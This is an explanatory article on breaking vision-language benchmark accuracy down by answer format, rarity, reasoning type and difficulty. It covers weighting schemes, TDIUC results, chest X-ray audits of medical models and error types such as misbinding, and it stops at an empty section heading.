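# Breaking Down Vision-Language Benchmark Scores by Answer Format, Rarity, Reasoning Type and Difficulty

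## What does a single accuracy score leave out?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. Chatbots that discuss an uploaded photograph, read a chart or describe an X-ray run on such models. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions about images, to compare VLMs. An *item* is one question with its image(s) and reference answer. The usual headline result is *aggregate accuracy*, the share of all items that a model answers correctly, with every item counted equally.

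A single accuracy score can combine results on very different kinds of questions. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that ordinary adults answer easily, such as reading a noisy label or following a line through intersections. The best of the eight models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, solved 65.6% of them under a lenient rule that gives credit if any of three attempts is right. The same model solved 83.4% of the questions that involve telling similar things apart but 27.5% of those that require counting, so the overall score is of little use to someone who wants a model to count boxes on a pallet.

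Researchers therefore label items and calculate accuracy separately for each label. Items that share a label form a *stratum* (plural *strata*), and the separate accuracies are *stratified results*. Four kinds of label matter most here. *Answer format* is the form the answer must take: yes/no, multiple choice, or open-ended (free text). *Rarity* is how seldom a case occurs, either in the world (prevalence) or in the data a model learned from (exposure), and the two can differ considerably. *Reasoning type* is the mental operation an item supposedly needs, such as recognition, recall or inference. *Difficulty* is how hard an item is. People can rate it directly, predict it from the item's features, or estimate it from who answers correctly.

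A benchmark item can be both rare and easy, so a benchmark's "rare" stratum need not overlap much with its "hard" one. In an invented example, the image is a chest X-ray of a person whose heart lies on the right side, the question is "What is unusual about the position of the heart?", and the reference answer is "It is on the right." The format is open-ended and the reasoning type is recognition. The case is rare in the sense of prevalence, since few people have such a heart, but the difficulty is low if nearly every radiologist answers correctly.

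### The total as a weighted average

Suppose a label sorts all of a benchmark's items into strata that do not overlap. Write wₖ for stratum k's share of the items and aₖ for a model's accuracy within it. Then aggregate accuracy A is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … = Σ wₖaₖ

The formula is exact. If the benchmark has n items, stratum k contains n·wₖ of them, and the model answers n·wₖ·aₖ of those correctly. Adding up the correct answers across strata and dividing by n gives the formula. A benchmark score therefore depends on the model's accuracy in each stratum and the benchmark's mix of items, and only the accuracies depend on the model.

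Since every aₖ lies between 0 and 1, a stratum with share w can move the total by at most w. If open-ended questions make up 10% of a benchmark, a model that goes from getting none of them right to getting all of them right gains 10 points. A model that fails them all can make up the loss by gaining about 11 points on the other 90%, so a respectable total can hide a serious gap. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) found that two medical models they audited missed every collapsed lung they were shown.

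Two models can also tie while failing in different places. Take a benchmark with 90% multiple-choice and 10% open-ended items, and two models with these accuracies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (90% of items) | 80% | 77% |
| Open-ended (10% of items) | 20% | 47% |
| Aggregate accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| Mean of the two strata | 50% | 62% |
| Harmonic mean of the two strata | 32% | about 58% |

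Model A gets 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74, and model B gets 0.9 × 77 + 0.1 × 47 = 74, so neither is better on overall accuracy. But B answers more than twice as many open-ended questions correctly (47% against 20%) and scores three points lower on multiple choice.

The HumanSightBench results contain a small real example of this. The category that Su and colleagues call Grounding has two parts, counting and "abstract concept", and the published percentages are consistent with 131 counting items and 33 abstract ones. Two models, Seed-Evolving and Qwen-3.8-Max, both score 31.1% on the category, or 51 items out of 164. Seed-Evolving got 34 counting items and 17 abstract ones right, while Qwen-3.8-Max got 30 and 21. If the two parts are weighted equally, the scores become 38.7% for Seed-Evolving and 43.3% for Qwen-3.8-Max. The tied score hid a difference between the models, but equal weighting made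 it look large. They differ by only four items in each part, which is weak evidence for preferring either one.

### Choosing an average means choosing weights

Aggregate accuracy is also called the *micro average*. It weights each stratum's accuracy by the stratum's share of the items, whereas the *macro average* weights each of the K strata equally, by 1/K. When the strata are all about the same size, the two averages are nearly equal. *Polytropos* (2026), a study of how VLMs describe cultural objects, uses 14 strata of 25 objects and one of 24, so the choice between micro and macro hardly matters. The choice can matter a lot in HumanSightBench, where the largest of seven categories is about 11 times the size of the smallest and two categories hold 70.9% of the items.

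The *harmonic mean* is K divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/aₖ. It falls sharply when accuracy on any one stratum is low, and it is zero if any accuracy is zero. For two strata it equals 2a₁a₂/(a₁ + a₂). This is a weighted average in which each stratum's weight is proportional to the *other* stratum's accuracy. Model A's harmonic mean puts a weight of 0.8 on its open-ended score of 20 and 0.2 on its multiple-choice score of 80, which gives 32. Model B's scores are closer together, so its weights are roughly 0.62 and 0.38. Because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the strata where a model is weaker, the weights can differ between two models on the same leaderboard.

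*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle long texts, combines three category scores using the harmonic mean, to keep a model with uneven scores from ranking too high. A model scoring 90, 90 and 30 gets 54, compared with an arithmetic mean of 70. The paper gives 50.6 instead of 54, which looks like a mistake.

"Overall score" on a leaderboard can mean any of these. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that many well-known collections of language tasks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, average over tasks by default. The overall figure in HumanSightBench averages over items. The ambiguity predates VLMs. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives the example of recommender systems, where averaging over ratings, users or the things recommended can lead to contradictory conclusions about which system is best.

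When two models answer the same items, changing the weights of the strata can reverse their ranking only if each model leads in at least one stratum. The weights are the same for both models, so the difference between their totals is Σ wₖdₖ, where wₖ is the weight of stratum k and dₖ is the first model's lead in it. If the first model is level or ahead in every stratum, no dₖ is negative, and no choice of weights can put it behind. If each model leads in some stratum, either one can be put ahead by a suitable choice of weights. In the worked example, A leads by 3 points on multiple choice and trails by 27 on open-ended items, so with an open-ended share of v, A's overall lead is 3 − 30v points. The models tie when the open-ended share is exactly 10%, and B is ahead at any larger share and A at any smaller one.

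GPT-6-Astra scores higher than Qwen-3.8-Max overall on HumanSightBench, 65.6% to 63.9%, but Qwen-3.8-Max scores higher on reading text, 62.7% to 58.0%, and on what the benchmark calls semantic recognition, 70.1% to 66.7%. A user who mainly needs text read from images has reason to rank Qwen-3.8-Max higher.

In two studies from neighbouring fields, changing how scores were averaged barely changed the model rankings. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 40 models for genetic sequences, compared a plain average over its 100 tasks with an average over 13 task categories. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean identical. *ATLAS* replaced its harmonic mean with an arithmetic one across 26 models and found a correlation of at least 0.995. But neither study concerns VLMs, and a rank correlation over dozens of models of very different strength will stay high even if a few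 closely ranked models change places. Those changes can matter to a reader choosing between the top two or three models.

*Balanced accuracy* is the macro average for questions about whether a condition is present, with items split into two strata by their true answer. It is the mean of *recall*, the accuracy on items where the condition is present, and *specificity*, the accuracy on items where it is absent. Suppose 5 of 100 scans show a tumour. A model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 95%, but its recall is 0 and its specificity is 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A model that always answers "yes" also scores 0.5, which is why Kale and Bajwa chose the measure for their audit. Random guessing averages 0.5 too, so that score counts as chance.

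### Which weights are the right ones?

Aggregate accuracy is the right summary of a benchmark when its mix of items matches what the model will be given in use. If an app for blind users is tested on a random sample of the questions its users ask, the share answered correctly estimates how often the app will be right. Giving rare kinds of question more weight would make that estimate worse.

Few public benchmarks have such a mix. Their proportions depend on what was easy to collect or what annotators thought to ask. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem for one label, difficulty. They treat a benchmark as a distribution of items from easy to hard, and bound how far a comparison of two models can shift when that distribution differs from the intended one. The bound is how steeply the gap between the models changes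 with difficulty, multiplied by how far the benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. The benchmark cannot misrank the two models if the true gap is larger than this bound, but if the gap is smaller, the ranking may be due to the mix of items.

If readers know the intended mix, they can put it into the formula. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends estimating the weights from usage logs or similar records. Suppose logs show that 40% of real questions need a free-text answer. Model A's expected accuracy is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56%, and model B's is 65%. Perhaps the most practical argument for publishing accuracies by stratum is that readers can make this calculation without running a new test.

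Without such knowledge, equal weights are the common fallback. Sun and colleagues argue that if nobody knows where along the difficulty scale two models differ, spreading the weight evenly is the only choice that preserves their average gap in the worst case. They call this a default and do not claim that it is always best. The argument applies less well to named categories because their number, unlike the length of a difficulty scale, depends on whoever defined them. For example, splitting "reading text" into printed and handwritten text gives reading twice the weight of each other category in a macro average.

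Equal weights can also make a system look more accurate than its users will find it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* presents a theoretical model in which a system's knowledge has gaps of varying width. Users' questions land in the wide gaps more often than in the narrow ones, but a benchmark that tests each gap once counts them all equally. In the paper's baseline case, the average error that users meet, measured as a variance, is twice what the benchmark reports.

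### From three answer types to twelve question types

Visual question answering results have been broken down by category since the task took its modern form. Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024) record in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* that COCO-QA, an early set of questions that a program generated from image captions, sorted them into object, colour, number and location. The split that became standard, into yes/no, number and "other", came with a much larger dataset. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected some 760,000 questions about photographs and cartoon scenes from paid online workers, with ten human answers to each question. An answer earned full marks if at least three people had given it. For the photographs, 38.4% of the questions took a yes/no answer, 12.3% took a number, and the rest were "other".

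Agrawal and colleagues' best model scored 57.75% overall when it had to produce its own answers. It scored 80.50% on yes/no questions, 36.77% on numbers and 43.08% on the rest, while people scored 95.77%, 83.39% and 72.67%. Two comparisons make the model's yes/no score less impressive. A program that answered "yes" to everything got 70.81% of the yes/no questions right, and 29.66% of the whole test. The language half of the model, run without any image, still scored 78.41% on yes/no questions. Adding the image raised accuracy by two points there and by thirteen on "other" questions, from 30.03% to 43.08%. The overall score therefore combines questions on which the image hardly helped with questions on which it helped a great deal.

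The three-way split also showed that systems with nearly equal overall scores could have different strengths. *Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering Based on Attributes and External Knowledge* (2016) reports overall accuracy of 58.66% for neural module networks, which assemble a small program of visual steps for each question, and 58.85% for stacked attention networks, which focus repeatedly on the relevant parts of the image. Neural module networks led by about two points on yes/no questions and by one on numbers, while stacked attention networks led by more than two on "other". Their overall ranking therefore depended on how many yes/no questions the workers had written.

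Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, objected that three classes were too coarse to be useful and that the overall score did not account for them. On the photograph questions of the 2015 dataset, a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "Is" or "Are" would raise overall accuracy by more than 5%. Answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would add only 4.1%, so a developer seeking a higher overall score would gain more by working on the "Is" and "Are" questions.

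The Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC) is a dataset of 1,654,167 questions in 12 types. Some types are classic computer-vision tasks, such as counting or naming a colour. Others involve judging a person's mood or saying what an object is good for. One type, "absurd", consists of questions about things that are not in the picture, for which the correct answer is "does not apply". The types vary greatly in size. Questions on whether an object is present number 657,134, or about 40% of the total, and absurd questions make up another 22%. Only 521 questions are about the use of objects, so that whole type contributes at most 0.03 percentage points to simple accuracy.

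To offset this, Kafle and Kanan proposed *mean-per-type* accuracy, the macro average over the 12 types, in arithmetic and harmonic versions. They added a *normalised* form that corrects for lopsided answer distributions within a type, such as counting, where "two" is the right answer to more than 35% of the questions. The normalised score computes accuracy separately for each distinct correct answer, averages those figures within each type, and then averages over types, so always answering "two" adds almost nothing to a model's score.

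They then trained existing algorithms on the dataset and scored them each way:

| Algorithm | Simple accuracy | Arithmetic mean-per-type | Harmonic mean-per-type | Normalised arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 81.07 | 60.87 | 42.80 | 31.36 |
| NMN | 79.56 | 62.59 | 51.87 | 34.00 |
| MCB | 79.20 | 65.75 | 58.03 | 39.81 |
| MCB-A | 81.86 | 67.90 | 60.47 | 42.24 |
| RAU | 84.26 | 67.81 | 59.00 | 41.04 |

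MLP is a plain neural network that receives the image and question features side by side. NMN is the neural module network. MCB combines the two sets of features more elaborately, MCB-A adds attention over parts of the image, and RAU processes the question in several passes.

The plain network (MLP) beats both MCB and NMN on simple accuracy but comes last in every other column. It leads MCB on three of the 12 question types and trails on nine. One of the three is the absurd type, where MLP scores 95.96% to MCB's 83.44%. Absurd questions make up 22% of the total, so that lead alone is worth about 2.8 points of simple accuracy, more than MLP's overall margin of 1.9 points. A model can also do well on absurd questions by answering "does not apply" too readily, which hurts its accuracy on genuine questions. There is therefore a strong case for comparing these two models by mean-per-type accuracy.

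The second reversal that Kafle and Kanan report, between RAU and MCB-A, is weaker than it looks. RAU scores 2.4 points higher on simple accuracy and 0.09 lower on arithmetic mean-per-type. The published scores for the object-use type are all multiples of 1/171, so the test evidently held 171 such questions, and MCB-A got six more of them right than RAU did. Those six questions, out of hundreds of thousands, move the arithmetic mean by 0.29 points, about three times the gap between the two algorithms. The harmonic and normalised scores separate them by more, but weighting strata equally lets a few answers in a very small stratum shift the average.

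The normalised scores also changed which tasks looked easy. MCB-A's score on recognising scenes fell from 93.06% to 38.53% once every distinct answer counted equally, and its score on naming the kind of object within a broader class fell from 85.54% to 23.22%. Both of the higher scores had depended on a few common answers. The clearest example was the 2016 challenge winner, which was MCB-A trained on two older datasets. One of them was the 2015 photograph questions, where 79% of the questions beginning "Is there a" were answered "yes". On TDIUC's evenly balanced questions about whether an object is present, the winner was right on 86.3% of those whose answer was "yes" and 11.2% of those whose answer was "no", a balanced accuracy of 0.49, which is slightly below chance. The same algorithm trained on TDIUC got 95.0% and 92.3%, so the winner's training data caused the problem.

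Both ways of reporting scores remained in use. For example, *Accuracy vs. Complexity* (Farazi, Khan and Barnes, 2020) reports scores for yes/no, number and "other" answers on one dataset, and scores for the 12 question types, with their means, on TDIUC.

### The top of a leaderboard in late 2026

Current models are far stronger than any of these, and the leading ones sit close together. One general leaderboard comes from Roboflow, a vendor of computer-vision tools that on its comparison page (2026) recommends its own detection model and deployment service to the same readers. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on November 10, 2026 with 89.4%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 87.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 86.5%. The overall figure is a macro average of five tasks: detecting objects, counting, identification, reading text and reasoning. (Detection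 has its own precision measure in place of accuracy, but the arithmetic of weights is the same.)

Carbon ties with Argon on identification and beats it on the other four tasks, so no reweighting of the five could put Argon ahead. Reweighting could, however, swap second and third place. Fable 5.2 leads Argon on counting and identification but trails by 6.2 points on reading text. For a user who doesn't need text reading, Fable 5.2 averages 88.3% on the remaining four tasks and Argon averages 87.9%. The text-reading scores, which decide the order of these two models, came from a single preliminary run per model.

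On the reasoning task alone, scores were even closer by November 19. Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Neon at 92.9% and both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra at 92.3%, each averaged over three runs at low reasoning effort. Single-run scores move in steps of about two-thirds of a point, which implies that the test has roughly 150 questions and that Gemini 4 Neon led by about one question.

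## Can a model with a passable score miss a whole category?

A model with a passable score can, in principle, miss a whole category. Suppose a benchmark asks the same number of yes/no questions about each of seven medical findings, and "yes" is the right answer half the time. A model that is perfect on six findings and answers "no" to every question about the seventh scores 92.9%, since half of those "no" answers are correct. Kale and Bajwa tested five open models on each finding separately and found two that missed every collapsed lung, but neither of those two had a passable score.

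### An audit with equal cells

The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest images from 30,805 patients. A program labelled them by extracting findings from the radiologists' reports. Kale and Bajwa sampled 72 images for each of the 84 combinations of sex (2), age band (3), finding (7) and label (present or absent). That makes 6,048 items, with 432 positive and 432 negative cases of each finding. Each item asks whether there is evidence of one finding, and the model must start with "Yes" or "No" and then explain briefly.

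When every combination of finding and correct answer has the same number of examples, accuracy equals balanced accuracy on each finding, and the micro and macro averages over findings are the same. In the full collection, fewer than 5% of the images are labeled with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse), so a model that always answered "no" would be more than 95% accurate on that finding.

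A test without negatives has the opposite problem. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) included 452 questions about findings that were all present. Given only the questions, MedGemma-27B scored 91.8% on this set, 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, which also saw the X-rays. Across all the paper's questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B without images had a balanced accuracy of 49.4%.

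Equal cells also make comparisons between groups of patients fairer. If enlarged hearts were more common among the older men in a sample than among the younger women, that difference could explain a gap in accuracy between the two groups. Kale and Bajwa gave every group the same findings in the same numbers, and after correcting for multiple tests they found no disparity by sex or age. However, the overall score no longer estimates how often a model would be right in a hospital, where most patients don't have most findings.

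### What the average could not locate

The table gives each model's aggregate accuracy, then its recall on the 432 positive cases of each finding. The number at the end of a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate accuracy | 69.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 51.8% |
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
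| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (hazy patches) | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule (a small, rounded spot) | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "yes" to only 83 of the 6,048 items and scored 50.2%, so Kale and Bajwa left it out of the per-finding analysis.

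HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 pneumothoraces, but their overall scores were already poor, at 53.4% and 51.8% on a test where chance is 50%. They are therefore weak evidence that a high score can hide a complete failure in one category, but they do show that an average can hide which findings a model is able to detect. On five of the seven findings, both models had a balanced accuracy between 49.9% and 50.3%. Nearly all of their performance above chance came from cardiomegaly and infiltration, where, by subtraction, HuatuoGPT-Vision must have averaged about 62% and Qwen2.5-VL about 56%. A model slightly better than chance on all seven findings could also score 53.4% overall.

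The two stronger models supply a better example of a misleading total. MedGemma leads Lingshu by almost eight points overall, yet on the pneumothorax questions alone Lingshu scores 76.7% and MedGemma 66.3%. A hospital that wanted help spotting collapsed lungs and chose by the overall score would get the model that misses 62% of them instead of the one that misses 33%. (Lingshu's higher recall has a cost: it raises a false alarm on about 14% of the negative cases, against about 5% for MedGemma.)

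The written explanations would not have alerted a reader either. HuatuoGPT-Vision often wrote that the "lung fields are well-expanded" about patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and Qwen2.5-VL correctly described the sign of a pneumothorax but then wrote that it was absent.

### Rival explanations

Zero out of 432 is extreme enough to suggest a fault in the test, and Kale and Bajwa checked for several. They first varied the wording, using four prompts that included a bare question, a forced one-word answer and an instruction to act as a radiologist. Qwen2.5-VL never answered "yes" for any of the 432 positive images under any prompt. Under the forced one-word prompt, HuatuoGPT-Vision's recall rose to 79.2% on nodules and 69.4% on effusions, but only to 6.2% on pneumothorax.

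Kale and Bajwa treat this contrast as an internal control. It shows that the prompt could get the model to answer "yes", but not that the model could detect nodules. False alarms rose by about as much as recall, so balanced accuracy barely changed. HuatuoGPT-Vision had become more likely to say "yes" to nodules and effusions, whether or not they were present.

Higher image resolution did not help Qwen2.5-VL, which still found none of 100 cases at the original 1,024 pixels a side. The audit had shrunk the images to 512 pixels, which could have hidden the edge of a collapsed lung because it can be a very thin line. Excluding X-rays with several findings, which might have confused the models, did not help either. On the 210 positive images labelled with pneumothorax alone, both failing models again found none, while MedGemma found 35.2% and Lingshu 60.0%. Both failing models did answer "yes"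 to other questions. Asked about 100 of the same images, they correctly confirmed every time that the image showed a chest X-ray and human ribs.

Increasing model size helped MedGemma detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung) much more than it helped Qwen2.5-VL. MedGemma's recall rose from 37.7% with 4 billion parameters to 56.5% with 27 billion. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ten times as large as the version in the main audit, found 19 of the 432 cases, or 4.4%. Its balanced accuracy of 51.6% implies about five false alarms among the 432 negatives, so its few "yes" answers were mostly correct, but it missed too many cases to be useful for detection.

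Newer models may do better. Lotfinia and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B, from the next generation of the same family, on 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, and measured a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. But that figure pools many findings, so it does not show whether the newer model detects a collapsed lung.

Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical adaptations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet Lingshu finds two-thirds of the pneumothoraces and HuatuoGPT-Vision finds none. One possible reason is that Lingshu was trained on some of the images in the audit. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Lingshu*, list ChestX-ray14 among the collections whose labels they turned into training captions and questions. Kale and Bajwa did not test for this overlap.

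### New labels for the same kind of image

Errors in the labels are a more serious worry. According to *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays*, some of the 5,302 images labelled as pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 don't show one. Wrong labels would lower every model's measured recall, but they could hardly explain why one model's recall is zero and another's is 67% on the same images. Some of the labelled X-rays also show patients after treatment, with a chest drain (a tube that lets the trapped air out) still in place, so a model could score well by recognising the tube.

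Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a set of 12,047 chest X-rays in which an outline marks each pneumothorax. They again drew 432 positive and 432 negative images, and divided the positives into three groups of 144 by the size of the outlined area:

| | Smallest third | Middle third | Largest third | All positives | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 84.7% | 90.3% | 83.3% | 86.1% | 25.0% |
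| MedGemma-4B | 39.6% | 46.5% | 54.9% | 47.0% | 4.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MedGemma did better on larger lesions, as one would expect if it was responding to the lesion itself. The failing models missed even the largest third, so small lesions cannot explain their zeros. (A zero count leaves room for a true rate slightly above zero, but not for a useful one.)

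SIIM-ACR is a subset of ChestX-ray14, according to Yuan, Hong and colleagues (2024) in *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation*, so Kale and Bajwa overstate the case when they call it an independent dataset. *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that the outlines were drawn with the help of AI tools and then reviewed by radiologists. The second test therefore uses better labels on images from the same source. This largely answers the objection about label noise, but it gives no evidence about X-rays from other hospitals, and Lingshu's 86.1% may again be partly due to exposure.

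### Do the failing models "see" the finding?

A model that answers "no" may have been close to answering "yes". To check, Kale and Bajwa looked at the probabilities each model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply. On X-rays with a pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL gave "Yes" an average of 2.6% of the combined probability, its lowest figure for any of the seven findings. HuatuoGPT-Vision gave it 25.3% and Lingshu 71.5%. On average, Qwen2.5-VL therefore strongly favored the wrong answer, and HuatuoGPT-Vision favored it less strongly.

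The probabilities still carried some information. If all 864 X-rays are ranked by the probability a model assigns to "Yes", the *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A useless ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.586 and HuatuoGPT-Vision 0.641, compared with 0.795 for MedGemma and 0.841 for Lingshu. Lowering the probability required for a "yes" would let the failing models catch some cases, but with AUROCs this low, it would also cause many false alarms.

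Kale and Bajwa then looked further inside, with a *linear probe*. This is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, here the list of numbers from which the model computes the first word of its answer. If the probe can tell positive from negative X-rays, those numbers contain information about the finding. The probe's AUROC on each set of images was:

| | ChestX-ray14 | ChestX-ray14, positives without a drain | SIIM-ACR |
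|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

Kale and Bajwa conclude from the SIIM-ACR column that the failing models represent the finding internally and suppress it at the output. The middle column is a reason for caution, because on images without a drain the probe did no better than chance for the failing models. This suggests that the probe had been detecting tubes. Kale and Bajwa give more weight to SIIM-ACR because the drain-free subset has only 92 positive images and its drain labels came from a model. They argue that the outline in SIIM-ACR guarantees that the pneumothorax is present.

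But an X-ray of a real pneumothorax can also show a chest tube. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary image classifier on SIIM-ACR's yes/no labels. Its AUROC was 0.909 on the whole test set but 0.455 on the X-rays that showed a tube or a pneumothorax but not both. A probe trained on the same labels could also rely on the tube. Kale and Bajwa tested for this by removing the direction in the internal activity that best indicated a tube, which changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.067. Testing the probe on X-rays that show only one of the two would be more convincing.

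Even a clean result would show only that a researcher with labelled examples can extract the finding from the model's internal activity, not that the model uses it when answering, as Kale and Bajwa acknowledge. Other work does support the idea that a network can hold useful information but make poor use of it in its output. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a classifier on X-rays in which drains and pneumothorax usually appeared together. On 100 test X-rays, its AUROC was 0.23 where only one of the two was present. Rescaling its scores separately for patients with and without a drain raised this to 0.73 without retraining the network. The correction requires knowing who has a drain, and Kale and Bajwa leave open whether any change at the output could fix the two failing VLMs.

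### Sorting errors instead of items

Accuracy within a stratum still combines missed findings and false alarms. MedGemma's accuracy is similar on atelectasis (63.2%) and pneumothorax (66.3%), but most of its errors are false alarms on atelectasis and missed findings on pneumothorax. On atelectasis it missed 23 of the 432 positive cases and wrongly flagged 295 of the 432 negatives, or about 68%. On pneumothorax it missed 269 positives and wrongly flagged about 22 negatives. A doctor would need to distrust its "yes" on atelectasis and its "no" on pneumothorax.

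A per-finding breakdown sorts questions by a label they have before any model answers. Each label covers both right and wrong answers, so the breakdown can give an accuracy for each finding. Separating misses from false alarms sorts only the errors, using a label that depends on the model's answer, so the same question can produce different kinds of error in different models.

An August 2026 benchmark goes much further in this second direction. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, collected 524 images of three to six similar things in a row, such as cars or cups, and wrote 9,580 questions about their colours and positions. Because they had recorded the colour of every object, they could check whether a wrong answer belonged to another object in the row. They call this *misbinding*: the model reports a colour that really is in the picture but attaches it to the wrong car. The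 two strongest models they tested had similar accuracy and a different mix of errors:

| Share of all questions | Qwen3-VL-Plus | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Misbinding | 9.3% | 5.8% |
| Answer matching no object in the row | 7.5% | 9.7% |
| Other wrong or unusable answers | 1.6% | 4.4% |

The two 95% intervals overlap for accuracy but not for misbinding (8.4% to 10.3%, and 5.0% to 6.5%). For a robot that must pick the red cup from a row of cups, the difference in misbinding may matter more than the 1.4-point difference in accuracy.

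These rates are shares of all questions. Shares of wrong answers can mislead because models make different numbers of errors. Misbinding makes up 50.4% of Qwen3-VL-Plus's errors and 60.1% of those of InternVL3-8B, a smaller open model. The relative difference is larger as a share of all questions, with InternVL3-8B's rate at 14.0%, about 1.5 times Qwen3-VL-Plus's.

The definitions behind the categories also need checking. When the question is "Where is the red car?", any wrong position in the row belongs to some other car, so Xu and colleagues' rule counts it as misbinding even if the model was guessing. They also report that 77% to 85% of misbindings, depending on the model, came from an immediate neighbour, and take this as a sign that adjacent objects compete. But about three-quarters of the rows contain only three objects. Picking one of the other objects at random would hit a neighbour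 roughly 60% of the time, so the reported rates exceed chance by only about 17 to 25 percentage points.

Knowing what kind of error a model makes is not enough to fix it. Cropping the image around the target object and rewording the question to match cut the misbinding rate of an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 34.3% to 15.2%, but the rate for Gemini-3.5-Flash rose from 7.2% to 9.0%. Another attempted fix was to have models list every object with its colour before answering. With InternVL3-8B, this reduced misbinding by 4.4 points but raised accuracy by only 1.5, so other errors must have increased by almost three points.

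## Does the answer format change what a model seems able to do?

In Kale and Bajwa's audit, changing the prompt made HuatuoGPT-Vision answer "yes" far more often when asked about nodules, but it did not make the model any better at detecting them. Other formats allow other shortcuts, so a model's yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended scores can differ for reasons that have little to do with what it can see in an image.

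Splitting an ordinary benchmark by format doesn't separate those causes, because the formats usually contain different questions. *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of satellite and aerial images, reports average scores of 52.6% on single-choice questions, 47.5% on true/false and 9.0% on fill-in-the-blank. The fill-in-the-blank questions may cover harder material. The true/false score is also weaker than it looks, since random guessing would average 50%.

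### Shortcuts, and a correction for one of them

A model that tends to answer "yes" to yes/no questions does well whenever "yes" is correct. To correct for this, evaluators can report accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", or average the two accuracies into balanced accuracy.

Multiple choice offers more shortcuts than free text. A model can guess, rule out implausible options and guess among the rest, or favour a particular letter or position. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gives an extreme example of favouring a position. Models had to give the volume of a 3D shape, first in free text and then by choosing from five options sorted by size, where the third was always correct. Accuracy rose by 39 points on average, although the images and the question stayed the same. Gemma4-31B went from 35.0% to 78.0%. Without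 any images it scored 100%, because it chose the third option every time.

The usual correction deals only with guessing. Suppose a model can answer a share s of the items and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, a score of 41.8% becomes 22.4%. With two options the formula reduces to 2a − 1, so 50% becomes zero.

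The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses blindly, but real models do neither on many items. A model that can always rule out two of four options but can't choose between the other two scores 50% on average, which the formula converts to a third of the questions answered. A model that tends to pick a plausible wrong option can score below 25%, which makes the corrected score negative. The score expected from random guessing also depends on the scoring rule. If a benchmark gives credit when any of three attempts is right, random guessing on four options succeeds 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the time.

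*Circular evaluation* is a stricter alternative. The model answers each question several times, with the options rotated each time, and gets credit only if it is right every time. With four options, random guessing earns credit on about 0.4% of the questions, and always answering "A" earns none.

Open-ended questions remove the answer options and the shortcuts they allow. But a grader then has to decide whether "fluid in the joint" matches a reference answer of "soft tissue fluid", which introduces grading errors.

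### Nine questions about each of 1,000 scans

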